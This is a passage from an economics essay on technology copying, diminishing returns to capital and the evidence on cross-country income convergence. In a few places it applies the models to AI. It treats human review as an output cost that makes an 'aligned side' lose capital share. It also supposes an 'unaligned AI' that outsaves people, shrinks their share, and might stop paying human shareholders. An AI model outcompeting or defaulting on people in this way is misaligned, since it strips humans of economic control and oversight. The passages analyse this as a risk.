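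Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), in *Distance to frontier, selection, and economic growth*, argue that an economy organised for copying is badly organised for inventing. In their model, firms do both, but managers' ability matters more for invention. A country far from the frontier can do well with what they call an investment-based strategy, in which established firms keep their managers and invest heavily. Some of those managers are mediocre, which does little harm while the main task is to install equipment that already works elsewhere. Closer to the frontier, a country does better with an innovation-based strategy, in which firms are younger, relationships are shorter, investment is lower, and managers who do badly lose their positions.

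An economy can make the switch too early or too late. A backward economy may switch too early, so limits on competition or subsidies for investment can help it for a while. But these policies create firms that profit from them. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002) assume that such firms can bribe politicians to keep the policies, which makes the economy more likely to get stuck before it reaches the frontier. Zilibotti's *Growing and Slowing Down Like China* applies the model to China, where reforms in the 1980s and 1990s brought very fast growth through investment and foreign technology. In this account, the 2008 stimulus package seems to have kept investment-led growth going too long.

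This trap is much less serious for compounding gaps than the threshold is. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes point out that a country in the model that never switches still grows at the frontier's rate in the long run, so it stops catching up but doesn't fall further behind.

### Methods designed for other places

A method may work badly in a follower's economy even if the follower has the skill and money to copy it. Economists call a technology appropriate if it suits its users' conditions. In 1998 Susanto Basu and David Weil published a model in which each advance helps only economies with a similar amount of capital per worker. A better combine harvester doesn't help a farmer who cuts grain with a sickle. The advance becomes useful once the farmer's country has accumulated enough capital, so a country that starts to save more can grow rapidly as more existing methods become useful to it.

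Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti argued in 2001 that firms in rich countries design machines for skilled workers because those are the workers they have. A poor country that installs the same machines has to staff them with less-skilled workers and gets less out of them. A productivity gap therefore remains even if every design is free and reaches every country the day it is invented.

A poor country often has little scope to adjust a method to its own mix of labour and capital. Verhoogen (2022), drawing on work by Frances Stewart in the 1970s, notes that an industry typically has only a few techniques available, each of which needs inputs in nearly fixed proportions. The technique also depends on the product, and a firm that wants to sell higher-quality goods usually needs newer equipment that uses more capital.

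On this view, it matters a great deal who does the research, and few countries do much of it. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes cite figures for 1996 in which five countries accounted for more than 80% of the world's formal research and development spending.

### Farm research and the wrong pests

It is usually hard to measure how well a technology fits a country. Farming is an exception, because much modern crop research aims at resistance to particular pests and diseases, and biologists know where most of these live. Agricultural research is also concentrated, with about half of all private investment in it taking place in the United States, according to *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*.

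Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, use this to test the theory. They combine data on plant varieties, patents and farm output with the worldwide ranges of crop pests and pathogens. Moscona (2023) gives the patent counts:

| Where the pest or pathogen lives | Patents worldwide per pest or pathogen |
|---|---|
| Present in the United States | 57.2 |
| Absent from the United States | 11.1 |
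| One country only: United States | 42.1 |
| One country only: India | 1.9 |
| One country only: Brazil | 1.0 |

Some of this difference could arise because American pests attack more valuable crops. But inventors in other countries also focus on the pests they have at home. On average, a country produces 1.7 patents for each pest found there and 0.1 for each pest that is not.

Moscona and Sastry find that fewer plant varieties move between countries with different pests, and that farms produce less where local pests differ from those in the countries that lead in research. Using a model, they estimate that technology's poor fit with local conditions explains 15–20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries, which is a large share for a single cause. The share could well be smaller in industries that depend less on the local environment.

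A field experiment described on the World Bank's Development Impact blog shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Some farmers could choose a new seed variety, while scientists chose the variety offered to others. Take-up was 18 percentage points, or 41%, lower when the scientists chose. The difference was greater on farms further from the laboratory where breeders had developed the seeds.

### When poor fit compounds

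Theory mostly predicts that poor fit will lower a follower's level of productivity rather than its growth rate. Suppose every frontier method is 80% as productive in the follower's conditions as in the leader's. Each improvement at the frontier still raises the follower's potential by the same percentage, so the follower stays 20% less productive than the leader but grows at the same rate. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes count Basu and Weil's model and Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model among those in which all countries grow at the same rate in the long run.

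Suppose instead that a fifth of each year's growth at the frontier comes from methods the follower cannot use. If the frontier grows at 3%, the methods open to the follower improve by only 2.4% a year. Unless the follower makes up the difference with its own inventions, its productivity relative to the frontier halves about every 115 years. Copying the usable methods faster cannot prevent this. An AI whose constraints rule out some of the leader's methods could be in either position.

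The second case requires frontier research to keep moving away from what the follower needs. Acemoglu (2022) thinks that technology is becoming less appropriate for developing countries. Genetic modification and large data sets let firms tailor their products more closely to rich markets. American companies have been developing production methods that use less labour, the resource poor countries have most of, and AI is adding to this trend. Differences in the relevant skills have also grown. Moscona and Sastry estimate productivity differences at a single point in time, so their result doesn't show whether the productivity loss from poor fit is growing.

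Follower countries can also adapt technology that doesn't suit their conditions. From the 1970s the Brazilian state research company Embrapa bred soybeans for the tropics and worked out how to treat the acidic soils of the country's savanna, which became one of the world's main farming regions. Brazil started with foreign crops and science, but it needed its own laboratories and years of public spending to make them work locally.

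## What a lasting productivity gap does to shares of capital and output

Even if copying holds a follower at a fixed fraction of the frontier's productivity, the follower has less to invest each year than the frontier does. Its share of total capital may level off or keep shrinking to almost nothing, depending on how much an extra machine adds to output in an economy that already has many.

### Why capital stops growing by itself

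A building firm with ten workers and no excavator gains a lot by buying one. A second is useful too, but a twentieth sits idle because nobody is free to drive it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. If the number of workers and the technology stay the same, each extra machine adds less than the last. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this is why reinvesting output in more capital cannot sustain growth in the standard models.

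The best known of these models is the one Robert Solow published in 1956. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, write it as

$$Y = K^{\alpha}(AL)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = sY - \delta K.$$

*Y* is annual output, *K* is the stock of capital and *L* is the number of workers. Productivity, *A*, multiplies the number of workers. The economy invests a fraction *s* of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year. The exponent α means that 1% more capital raises output by about α%. In competitive markets, α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which is roughly a third.

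With α at one third, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26%, so investment also rises by 26%, while the amount of capital that wears out doubles.

Suppose the workforce grows 1% a year (*n*), productivity grows 2% (*g*), and 3% of capital wears out (δ). For capital to grow as fast as the workforce and productivity combined, investment must equal *n* + *g* + δ, or 6% of the capital stock. An economy that saves 18% of its output invests this much when its capital is worth three years' output. If its capital is worth only two years' output, the same saving is 9% of the capital stock, and capital grows 3 points faster than the workforce and productivity combined. If its capital is worth four years' output, the saving is 4.5% of the capital stock, and capital grows 1.5 points slower than they do.

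The same argument in symbols uses *k* = *K*/(*AL*), the capital per worker after adjusting for productivity:

$$\frac{1}{k}\frac{dk}{dt} = s k^{\alpha-1} - (n+g+\delta), \qquad k^* = \left(\frac{s}{n+g+\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

The second expression is the level at which *k* stops changing. It depends on how much a country saves and how fast its population grows, so each country has its own long-run path. If one country saves twice the share of output that another does and they are otherwise alike, its workers end up producing 41% more, but their output grows no faster in the long run. Mankiw and colleagues therefore stress that the model predicts only conditional convergence.

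### The speed of convergence

Suppose a country's capital is 1% below its long-run path. Its output, and so its investment, is only α% below. Investment is therefore about (1 − α)% higher than usual relative to the capital stock. The usual rate is *n* + *g* + δ, so each year the country closes a fraction

$$\lambda = (1-\alpha)(n+g+\delta)$$

of its remaining distance. The formula is an approximation that works best near the path.

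If *n* + *g* + δ is 6% and α is one third, λ is 4% a year, and a country covers half the distance to its steady state in about 17 years. Mankiw and colleagues argue that α should cover skills as well as machines, because people give up current output to build both. That raises α to about two thirds, which lowers λ to 2% and lengthens the half-life to 35 years, closer to the speeds they measure across countries. If α were 0.9, the half-life would be 116 years.

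After a country lost half its capital in a war, its capital stock would at first grow 3.5 percentage points a year faster than its long-run rate if α were one third, but only 0.4 points faster if α were 0.9.

### Why shares settle in the Solow model

Suppose two groups have equally large workforces that grow at the same rate, and both groups save the same fraction of output. The leader's productivity is *T* and the follower's is *A*. Both groups approach the same *k*\*, so in the long run the leader has *k*\**T* of capital per worker and the follower has *k*\**A*. The leader therefore has *T*/*A* times as much capital and output as the follower. If copying holds *T*/*A* at 1.2, the follower's shares of capital and output both settle at about 45%.

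The follower's total loss of output is larger than its initial loss. Suppose the follower gets 5% less output than the leader from the same capital and number of workers. It invests 5% less, so its capital eventually falls by 5%. This lowers output by a further α times 5%, which lowers investment again. Each loss of capital is α times the one before, so the total loss of capital is roughly 5% divided by (1 − α). The next table gives the exact long-run figures, with *n* + *g* + δ at 6%.

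| Capital share α | Distance closed each year (λ) | Half-life | Follower's capital relative to the leader's | Follower's share of all capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4% | 17 years | 93% | 48% |
| 2/3 | 2% | 35 years | 86% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 116 years | 60% | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | never | falls towards zero | falls towards zero |

If α is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the follower's share levels off. If α is 1, every round is the same size, so the loss keeps growing.

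### When machines replace workers

The twentieth excavator sits idle because it needs a driver. If excavators drove themselves, and automated factories built them, the twentieth could add as much output as the first. As capital replaces labour in this way, α rises towards 1.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this by dividing all work into small tasks, which machines take over in order of complexity. Once machines can do every task, output is

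$$Y = A(K + L),$$

where *A* is now the annual output from a unit of capital. A machine and a worker are interchangeable, and because the economy can build machines much faster than it can raise workers, labour soon contributes almost nothing to the total. Output is then proportional to capital. In Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), capital in an economy of this kind grows at the rate

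$$\frac{1}{K}\frac{dK}{dt} = sA - \delta.$$

*K* does not appear on the right-hand side, so a group with little capital grows no faster than a group with a lot. Economists studied such models well before anyone connected them with AI. Mankiw and colleagues point out that these models predict no convergence, and that a country that saves more grows faster indefinitely.

In that case, even a follower that has copied every method stops catching up. Suppose the leader has 10 units of capital and the follower has 1, and each also has labour equivalent to 1 unit. Their outputs are in the ratio 11 to 2, and this ratio never changes if they save at the same rate and their capital doesn't wear out. In the Solow model, by contrast, two groups that differed only in their starting capital would end up with the same output.

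Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expects the same for countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly because better equipment and methods can make their plentiful labour much more productive. If capital can do the work instead, their incomes per head stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. The essay credits this point to Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), who warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that labour-saving technology could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy.

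### Half a point a year

Korinek and Suh model a single economy, but their equation for capital growth also applies to two groups that differ only in productivity. The leader's capital grows at the rate *sT* − δ and the follower's at *sA* − δ. The difference is *s*(*T* − *A*), which doesn't depend on δ, the rate at which capital wears out.

Suppose the leader's saving adds 10% to its capital each year before depreciation, and the follower is 5% less productive. The follower's saving then adds 9.5%, so its capital grows half a percentage point a year more slowly for as long as the productivity gap lasts. If the two start with equal capital, the follower has about 38% of their combined capital after 100 years and 8% after 500.

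The same productivity gap makes a larger difference to growth in an economy that grows faster. In Korinek and Suh's main simulations, a unit of capital produces half its value each year, and a fully automated economy eventually invests 56% of its output. Investment then adds 28% to the capital stock each year, depreciation removes 10%, and the economy grows 18% a year. A follower that is 5% less productive and invests the same share of its output grows 1.4 percentage points more slowly.

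| Years | Labour still needed (α = 1/3) | Machines replace labour, leader's saving adds 10% a year | Machines replace labour, leader's saving adds 28% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 48% | 44% | 33% |
| 100 | 48% | 38% | 20% |
| 200 | 48% | 27% | 6% |
| 500 | 48% | 8% | 0.1% |

Each column gives the share of capital held by a follower that is always 5% less productive than the leader. The productivity gap never widens, so it would count as stable in Nelson and Phelps's model of copying.

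Under full automation, a gap in levels therefore becomes a gap in growth rates. While labour is scarce, an aligned side that loses a tenth of its output to human review can keep a little under half of total output. But if output depends only on capital, and saving adds 10% a year to the other side's capital, the aligned side's capital grows one percentage point more slowly and its share of capital falls to 27% after a century.

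In these figures, the frontier's productivity is constant. If it instead rises by 1% a year and the follower stays 5% behind, capital grows at a faster rate each year on both sides, and the gap between the two growth rates widens. If the leader's saving starts at 10% a year, the follower's share is then 30% after 100 years instead of 38%, and 4% after 200 years instead of 27%.

### Saving more to make up the difference

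A less productive follower can keep its share of capital by saving a larger fraction of its output. If its productivity is 95% of the leader's, that fraction has to be 1/0.95 times the leader's, or about 5% larger. For example, if the leader saves 20% of its output, the follower needs to save about 21%.

With equal capital, the leader produces 100 units, invests 20 and consumes 80, while the follower produces 95, invests 20 and consumes 75. The follower consumes 6% less, but both sides' capital grows at the same rate. The productivity gap is therefore a fixed loss again, and the follower keeps half the capital and about 49% of the output.

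People might not do this unless they care about their share. In Korinek and Suh's model, households choose how much to save by weighing consumption now against consumption later, and the economy's growth rate under full automation is

$$\frac{A - \rho - \delta}{\eta}.$$

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rising consumption. With the values in the simulations (ρ = 4%, η = 2), households in a follower economy that is 5% less productive than the leader would raise their saving rate only from 56.0% to 56.3%. Their economy would grow 16.75% a year, while the leader would grow 18%. To keep pace, they would have to save 59%, which they would choose only if they discounted the future at 1.5% a year.

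A follower also cannot save more than it produces, so one that is 5% less productive cannot match a leader that saves more than 95% of its output.

Differences in saving can also matter more than differences in productivity. Trammell argues that if almost all income comes from capital and some people persistently save more than others, the high savers eventually own nearly everything. An unaligned AI with nobody to support could reinvest almost all it produced. With Korinek and Suh's figures, it would add nearly 50% a year to its capital, while people who saved 56% of their output would add 28%. Even if both used the same methods, the people's share would fall from half to about 10% within ten years. In principle, people could save as much as the AI, but only by giving up nearly all their consumption.

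Owning part of the leader's capital might be easier. An investor in a less productive country can buy shares in companies in a more productive one and earn the higher return. Trammell finds that if everyone earned the same return, saved at the same rate, paid the same taxes and avoided large losses, inequality would settle at a high level instead of growing. But according to the essay, the best investments will probably stay open mainly to large investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The strategy also depends on the leader paying its shareholders. Countries that trade with each other usually have reason to enforce those payments, but an unaligned AI that no longer needed human courts or customers might not.

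### Whether returns to capital could stay constant

Today's economies are much closer to the Solow model. In a review revised in September 2025, Trammell and Korinek find that capital and labour still complement each other, growth is not speeding up, and any rise in capital's share of income has been modest. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers three paths to 2030. On the most modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by then.

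But Trammell and Korinek also give a reason to expect full automation eventually. If people can build machines that do all human work at some fixed cost, and wages keep rising, the machines will at some point be cheaper than workers. Capital would then replace labour even if the machines never improved, although improvement would bring the date forward.

Constant returns could also begin before machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, if machines can do 90% of tasks and there are fewer than nine units of capital per unit of labour, the remaining tasks don't provide enough work for everyone. Some people therefore work on tasks that machines can also do, and an extra machine is worth as much as an extra worker. This may be temporary. In one simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly and the rest slowly. Labour stops being scarce at first, but by about year nine the economy has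 built so much capital that workers are scarce again and diminishing returns resume.

Land and minerals could have the same effect, because nobody can build more of them. If they receive 10% of income, as in another of Korinek and Suh's simulations, α under full automation is 0.9. With no other technical progress, capital eventually stops growing. A follower that is 5% less productive would then settle at 60% of the leader's capital, as in the earlier table, provided each side kept its own land. This protection would weaken if the leader, as it grew richer, could buy the follower's land.

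Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5% and see no clear sign that it is rising. At exactly 5%, α would be 0.95 and the same follower would settle at 36% of the leader's capital, or about 26% of the total. It might approach that level fairly quickly, because λ rises with the growth rate. If the economy grew 20% a year and 5% of capital wore out each year, the half-life would be about 55 years.

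Albrecht raises another objection in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, arguing that capital can push labour's share of income to zero only if its return always covers depreciation and the reward savers need for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's AI model lowers the value of the chips that firms bought this year. Trammell cites an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year. If all capital lost value that fast, saving 56% of output would no longer be enough for growth in Korinek and Suh's economy.

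The follower's share of capital can keep falling even when depreciation is high. Suppose saving adds 10% a year to the leader's capital and 9.5% to the follower's, and both lose 9.7% to depreciation. The leader's capital grows 0.3% a year and the follower's shrinks 0.2%, so their growth rates still differ by half a percentage point. Depreciation has to exceed 10% before the shares stop moving. Neither side can then grow by accumulating machines alone, and capital settles at a fixed multiple of labour on each side.

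It would be hard to tell early on whether returns to capital were constant or diminishing very slowly. Suppose a follower starts with half of the total capital and is 5% less productive, and the leader's investment equals 6% of its capital each year. After 50 years, the follower has about 47% of the capital if returns diminish slowly (α = 0.9) and 46% if they are constant (α = 1). After 500 years, it has 38% if returns diminish slowly and 18% if they are constant.

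## What the record of countries shows

In 1950, income per head in the United States was 17 times India's. It was nearly 30 times India's by 1990, but only 9 times by 2017, according to *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021). India's income per head therefore grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the United States for forty years, and then about 4.5 points a year faster for almost thirty. Someone extending the first trend in 1990 would have expected India's relative income to shrink towards zero. The average poor country also went from falling behind to catching up in the 1990s, though less sharply, and it may since have started falling behind again.

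### Growth and starting income

Economists usually test for convergence by checking whether the countries that started poorer grew faster. They plot each country's average growth over *s* years against its income per head at the start, *y*, and fit a line. In the form that Barro and Sala-i-Martin used in 1992, the line is

$$\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{y_{t+s}}{y_t} = c - \frac{1-e^{-\beta s}}{s}\,\ln y_t + \varepsilon,$$

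where *c* is a constant and ε covers everything else that affected the country's growth. β is the speed of convergence. If it is 2% a year, a country with a quarter of another's income at first grows about 2.8 percentage points faster (0.02 × ln 4), and after 35 years it has half the other's income. If β is zero, starting income doesn't predict growth. If β is negative, the rich grow faster and the gap compounds.

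A positive β means that poorer countries tend to grow faster, which economists call β-convergence. It does not guarantee that the spread of incomes narrows, which they call σ-convergence. Very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves, yet heights are as spread out as they were a few generations ago, because other causes keep producing new tall and short people. Similarly, with β at 0.4% a year, today's income differences between countries shrink by about 8% over 20 years, while wars, reforms and lucky discoveries create new ones. Suppose a typical country's income is above or below the average by a factor of about 3.3. If growth rates over those 20 years also differ by a typical 2.4 percentage points a year for reasons unrelated to starting income, the spread stays the same.

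The test also counts every country once, so Benin has the same weight as China. That suits a study of why countries succeed or fail, but it can mislead about shares of world output, which depend on size.

### A century of divergence

The longest record comes from Lant Pritchett's 1997 article "Divergence, Big Time". *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) summarises it as showing that the ratio of income per head between the richest and poorest countries rose by a factor of five from 1870 to 1990. That is an average difference in growth of about 1.3 percentage points a year.

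Hardly any poor country kept national accounts in 1870, so Pritchett had to infer how poor they had been. He argued that no population could have survived on less than about $250 a head a year in 1985 prices. American income per head rose almost ninefold between 1870 and 1990. If a country with $1,000 a head in 1990 had grown as fast as the United States, it would have started with about $115, too little to live on. A country with that income in 1990 must therefore have started higher and grown more slowly.

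In 1986, William Baumol compared 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979 and found that those that started poorer had grown much faster. Two years later, Bradford De Long pointed out that Baumol's list consisted of countries that were rich by 1979. It left out Argentina, which had looked promising in the late nineteenth century. When De Long chose countries by how promising they had looked in 1870, the convergence largely disappeared.

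Pritchett's figures fit Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes's model better than the idea that copying always keeps followers a fixed distance behind the leaders. In the model, some countries keep falling further behind, while others fall further behind only until the gap stabilizes. In the second group, the gap can widen for long enough to look like permanent divergence.

From 1960, when most governments had begun to publish national accounts, Kremer and colleagues find neither convergence nor divergence in the early years, then a move towards divergence in the late 1970s and early 1980s. β would also be about zero if every country copied just enough to keep its relative position, so the lack of convergence in these decades does not show that copying had failed.

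### About 2% a year between similar economies

In 1992, Barro and Sala-i-Martin found that the income gap between poorer and richer American states shrank by about 2% a year. Across countries, they found a similar catch-up rate only when they compared countries with similar school enrolment and government spending. Mankiw, Romer and Weil obtained much the same result that year from data for 1960 to 1985. After allowing for investment, population growth and schooling, they estimated a catch-up rate of 1.4% to 2% a year, depending on the group of countries.

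Economists have found the 2% figure so often that Barro called it an "iron law", although his later work with longer historical data puts it nearer 1.7%. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found a similar speed in 1995 by comparing only countries that were open to trade. From 1970 to 1989, the rich countries in this group grew 2.3% a year and the developing ones 4.5%. A benefit from openness would fit well with the idea that poor countries catch up by copying technology, but Francisco Rodríguez and Dani Rodrik later showed that the openness measure predicted growth mainly because of two components, black-market exchange rates and state control of exports, which may reflect bad government in general.

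The 2% is not an estimate of the copying rate. In Nelson and Phelps's equation, a follower near its steady state closes a fraction φ + *d* of its remaining distance each year, where φ is the copying rate and *d* is the growth difference. If copying alone produced the 2% and *d* were 1 point, φ would be 1%, and the leader would end up twice as productive as the follower. But Mankiw and colleagues get a speed of 2% from the accumulation of machines and skills, in a model without copying. Growth regressions of this kind cannot separate copying from accumulation.

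### When poor countries began to gain

Marginal Revolution's *Convergence, Big Time* (2018) observes that convergence began just about when Pritchett's study ended. A 2018 analysis by the Center for Global Development found that 65% of the 43 countries the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990 had since grown faster than the average rich country, as had 82% of the 62 middle-income countries.

Kremer and colleagues measured the change by running the same regression on successive ten-year periods. Incomes diverged at 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995 and converged at 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. Patel and colleagues fixed the end of the period and moved the start. They found no significant convergence with any starting year from 1960 to 1995, but with later starting years they found it in all three standard international data sets. Mendez (2026) re-estimates the speed of convergence since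 2000 in *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries* and gets nearly the same answer as they do.

| Economies and period | Compared with similar economies only? | Convergence per year | Initial growth advantage of a country with a quarter of another's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states (Barro and Sala-i-Martin) | No | 2% | 2.8 points |
| Countries, 1960–1985 (Barro and Sala-i-Martin) | Yes | 2% | 2.8 points |
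| Countries, 1985–1995 (Kremer and colleagues) | No | −0.5% | −0.7 points |
| Countries, 2005–2015 (Kremer and colleagues) | No | 0.7% | 1.0 points |
| 124 countries, 2000–2019 (Patel and colleagues) | No | 0.4% | 0.6 points |
| Countries since 2000 (Mendez) | No | 0.36% | 0.5 points |

A typical poor country would need about 170 years to close half its income gap with rich countries at the speed Patel and colleagues estimate. Their margin of error runs from about 95 years to almost 600. The spread of incomes across countries did not begin to narrow until after the 2008 financial crisis, and then only slightly.

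The change was mostly due to faster growth in poor countries. Average growth fell by about half a percentage point in rich countries, while it rose by a little under one point in low-income countries and by about one and a half in middle-income countries. Incomes shrank on average in 42% of low-income countries over the 1980s, compared with 16% over the 2010s. Sub-Saharan Africa gained least, and without it the speed of convergence would be about three quarters of a point higher.

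Middle-income countries grew fastest, which is evidence against the popular worry that countries get stuck once their wages are too high to compete with poorer countries but they can't yet compete through innovation. It also fits poorly with the simplest models of copying. If every country copied at the same rate, the poorest would grow fastest under both the Nelson–Phelps equation and the logistic one. Faster growth in the middle makes more sense if the poorest countries have less absorptive capacity and so copy more slowly.

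### Why the gap between the two kinds of convergence closed

Conditional convergence was present throughout, and Kremer and colleagues find no clear sign that it sped up. They trace the change to the factors that economists hold equal when they measure conditional convergence, such as schooling, policies and institutions.

The argument uses a simple identity, in which the difference between two countries' growth rates is the part due to income plus the part due to institutions. Suppose one country is 2.7 times as rich as another and would grow 1 percentage point more slowly if their institutions were equally good. But its institutions score one unit higher, and each unit adds 1.5 points to growth, so it grows half a point faster. If a unit later adds only 0.3 points, the richer country grows 0.7 points more slowly. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the swing from divergence to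 convergence even though countries with equally good institutions converge at the same rate as before.

A country whose political rights scored one standard deviation higher in 1985 grew 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade, but by 2005–2015 that advantage was negligible. Poor countries' policies and institutions had also become more like those of rich countries, converging on 17 of the 20 measures that could be compared over time. However, the relationship between a country's income and its institutions remained about as steep as before.

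Kremer and colleagues are unsure why institutions stopped predicting growth. Perhaps only terrible institutions do serious harm, and fewer countries now have them. Or perhaps economists in the 1990s tested so many explanations on so few countries that some of their results were due to chance. The second possibility would be a problem for anyone forecasting which follower countries will catch up, because it would mean the old list of requirements never predicted growth very well.

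### Countries with paths of their own

In a 2021 comment on the article, Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina objected that these regressions leave out country fixed effects. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each country that captures all the lasting reasons, measured or not, why its income tends to be high or low.

Suppose one country's long-run path is at 20% of the frontier's income, another's is at 80%, and both countries are on their paths. Both grow at the frontier's rate, so a regression without fixed effects gives a β of zero. But if a war halved either country's income, that income might recover quickly. The regression therefore understates how fast countries approach their own paths. The size of the error also depends on how far countries are from their paths, so β can rise from one decade to the next even though no country has started to adjust faster. When Acemoglu and Molina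 included fixed effects, they found no major change in convergence since the 1980s, and democracy still had a strong effect on growth.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the fixed effects remove what they want to study. Most of what matters for a poor country's people is whether its long-run path is at 20% of the frontier or at 40%. When Kremer and colleagues let the fixed effects change each decade, the effects converged from the 1990s onwards.

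This reply seems right about whether gaps compound, because a country that quickly approaches a low path is still poor. But the objection limits what we can learn about copying from the episode. Better government, more schooling or higher export prices may have raised followers' paths, so the rise in β from −0.5% to 0.7% is not evidence that they learned to copy faster.

### Falling back from above

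Imam (2026) raises a different problem in *Convergence from Above*. If rich countries grow more slowly than poor ones, poor countries could be rising or some rich ones could be slipping.

Imam estimates the income that each country's investment, population growth and schooling would normally support, and compares it with actual income in five-year periods from 1960 to 2019. Japan after the late 1980s and parts of southern Europe before the euro crisis were well above their estimated incomes. Countries above their estimates tend to slow down. Each additional standard deviation above the estimate is associated with growth about 2 percentage points a year lower over the next five years. Among countries with more than 80% of the frontier's output per worker, 21% of those above their estimated income fell below the 80% level within five years, compared with 8% of those below their estimated income.

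Imam then divides the convergence the model can explain into catching up from below and falling back from above. Falling back accounts for about a third of this explained convergence over the whole period, and for less since 1990, when large emerging economies were growing fast. Part of the total change in the spread of incomes remains unexplained.

The estimated paths are also uncertain. A country in a temporary boom looks too rich for its fundamentals and then slows when the boom ends, whether or not its long-run prospects have worsened. Imam's checks reduce this problem but do not remove it.

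If the estimate is roughly right, though, some of the convergence since 1960 did not help followers catch up. Japan and Italy were behind the United States on most measures of productivity. When their growth slows, the spread of incomes narrows without bringing any country closer to the frontier.

### The reversal

Some economists never accepted that a new era of convergence had begun. In VoxEU's *It's too soon for optimism about convergence*, Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou noted that a period such as 1995 to 2010 is too short to separate a trend from events like the dot-com bubble and the worst global slowdown since the 1930s. When they measured growth using 1960 as a fixed starting point, they found no unconditional convergence. The American Economic Association's *The convergence hypothesis* (2020) summarises their longer review of the evidence, which found that most low-income countries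 had been unable to sustain their growth spurts.

The economists Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian announced a new era in a 2021 article, which described growth as "unambiguously characterized by unconditional convergence" and used data that ended in 2019. By January 2026, they had published an essay called *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2026). *Is GDP a kind of factory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports their conclusion that the trend has reversed and poor countries are falling behind again.

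Zongyuan Zoe Liu reaches a similar conclusion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence* (2026). In Liu's account, the catch-up of 2000 to 2015 was driven by commodity booms, the spread of international supply chains into poorer countries, and inflows of foreign capital. Developing countries can no longer rely on any of these to the same extent. Governments now restrict trade, technology and investment for security reasons, and climate and labour rules have made it more expensive to sell to rich countries.

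Liu also argues that the great successes of catch-up growth had unusual help. During the Cold War, the United States wanted Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to prosper, so it gave them military protection, aid, and access to its market and technology, and it tolerated their protectionism. If that is right, these countries copied as fast as they did partly because the leader was willing to be copied. A follower whose leader sees it as a rival should expect to copy more slowly, even with equally good schools and engineers.

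The reversal looks different when large countries are given more weight. China's income per head rose from 29.2% of the American level in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026, the economist Keun Lee reports on interest.co.nz, so it still grew about 2.7 percentage points a year faster than America's. India is also gaining, though more slowly.

The blog post *Is capitalist core exploiting the periphery, or is it just Deep Roots?* makes a longer comparison, treating all developing countries as one group. Their income per head rose from 11.5% of the rich countries' level in 1990 to 23.7% in 2023, or from 14.4% to 20.4% without China. With China included, it grew about 2.2 percentage points a year faster than in rich countries; without China, it grew about 1.1 points faster. Only 63 of the 106 developing countries raised their income per head relative to the rich countries.

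Most people in poor countries live in places that have gained on the frontier since 1990, but about four in ten poor countries have not gained. A forecast made in 2026 of today's poorer countries' share of world output in fifty years would depend mainly on China and India. A forecast for a small African economy should give much more weight to the countries that lost ground.

### How much of the catch-up was copying

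The LessWrong essay also describes the writer David Oks's argument that China caused the whole episode. As China built factories and cities, it bought enormous amounts of copper, iron ore, soybeans and oil, and the countries that sold them boomed. When Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s, those countries' growth collapsed.

A copper boom can raise a country's growth without improving its production methods. Higher prices alone do not increase GDP measured at constant prices, but the extra income pays for new mines, roads, houses and government jobs, which do count toward GDP. Most of these gains can be temporary. According to the essay, many exporters in Africa and Latin America spent the income on consumption, property, public payrolls and debt payments, and their manufacturing was weaker after the boom than before it, partly because Chinese goods had displaced their own.

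The timing only partly fits Oks's argument. Commodity prices were low for most of the 1990s and began their steep rise in about 2003, whereas Kremer and colleagues date the move towards convergence from the late 1980s. They also find that the trend remains when they exclude resource-rich countries. That check is limited, because it drops only countries where natural resources at some point made up at least three quarters of GDP, and so keeps copper and soybean exporters such as Zambia, Peru and Brazil. Commodities could well explain much of the convergence after 2003 and why it ended, but probably not why it began.

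War and debt distort the record in the other direction, because they can make a country fall behind however well it copies technology. Milanovic (2005) found that the greater likelihood of war and civil conflict was the most important reason the poorest countries had fallen further behind over the previous twenty years. Mexico's default in 1982 began a decade of debt crises across Latin America and Africa, during which governments cut investment and incomes stagnated. When Kremer and colleagues exclude the countries with the worst growth collapses, the divergence of the late 1970s and early 1980s disappears, but the later move towards convergence hardly changes. Wars and financial crises may therefore explain much of the evidence from those years that poor countries cannot keep up.

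Banking crises also contribute to the falling back that Imam studies. A country whose income was 10% further above its estimated path had a roughly 15% higher risk of a banking crisis. Imam found no reliable link of this kind for government debt crises.

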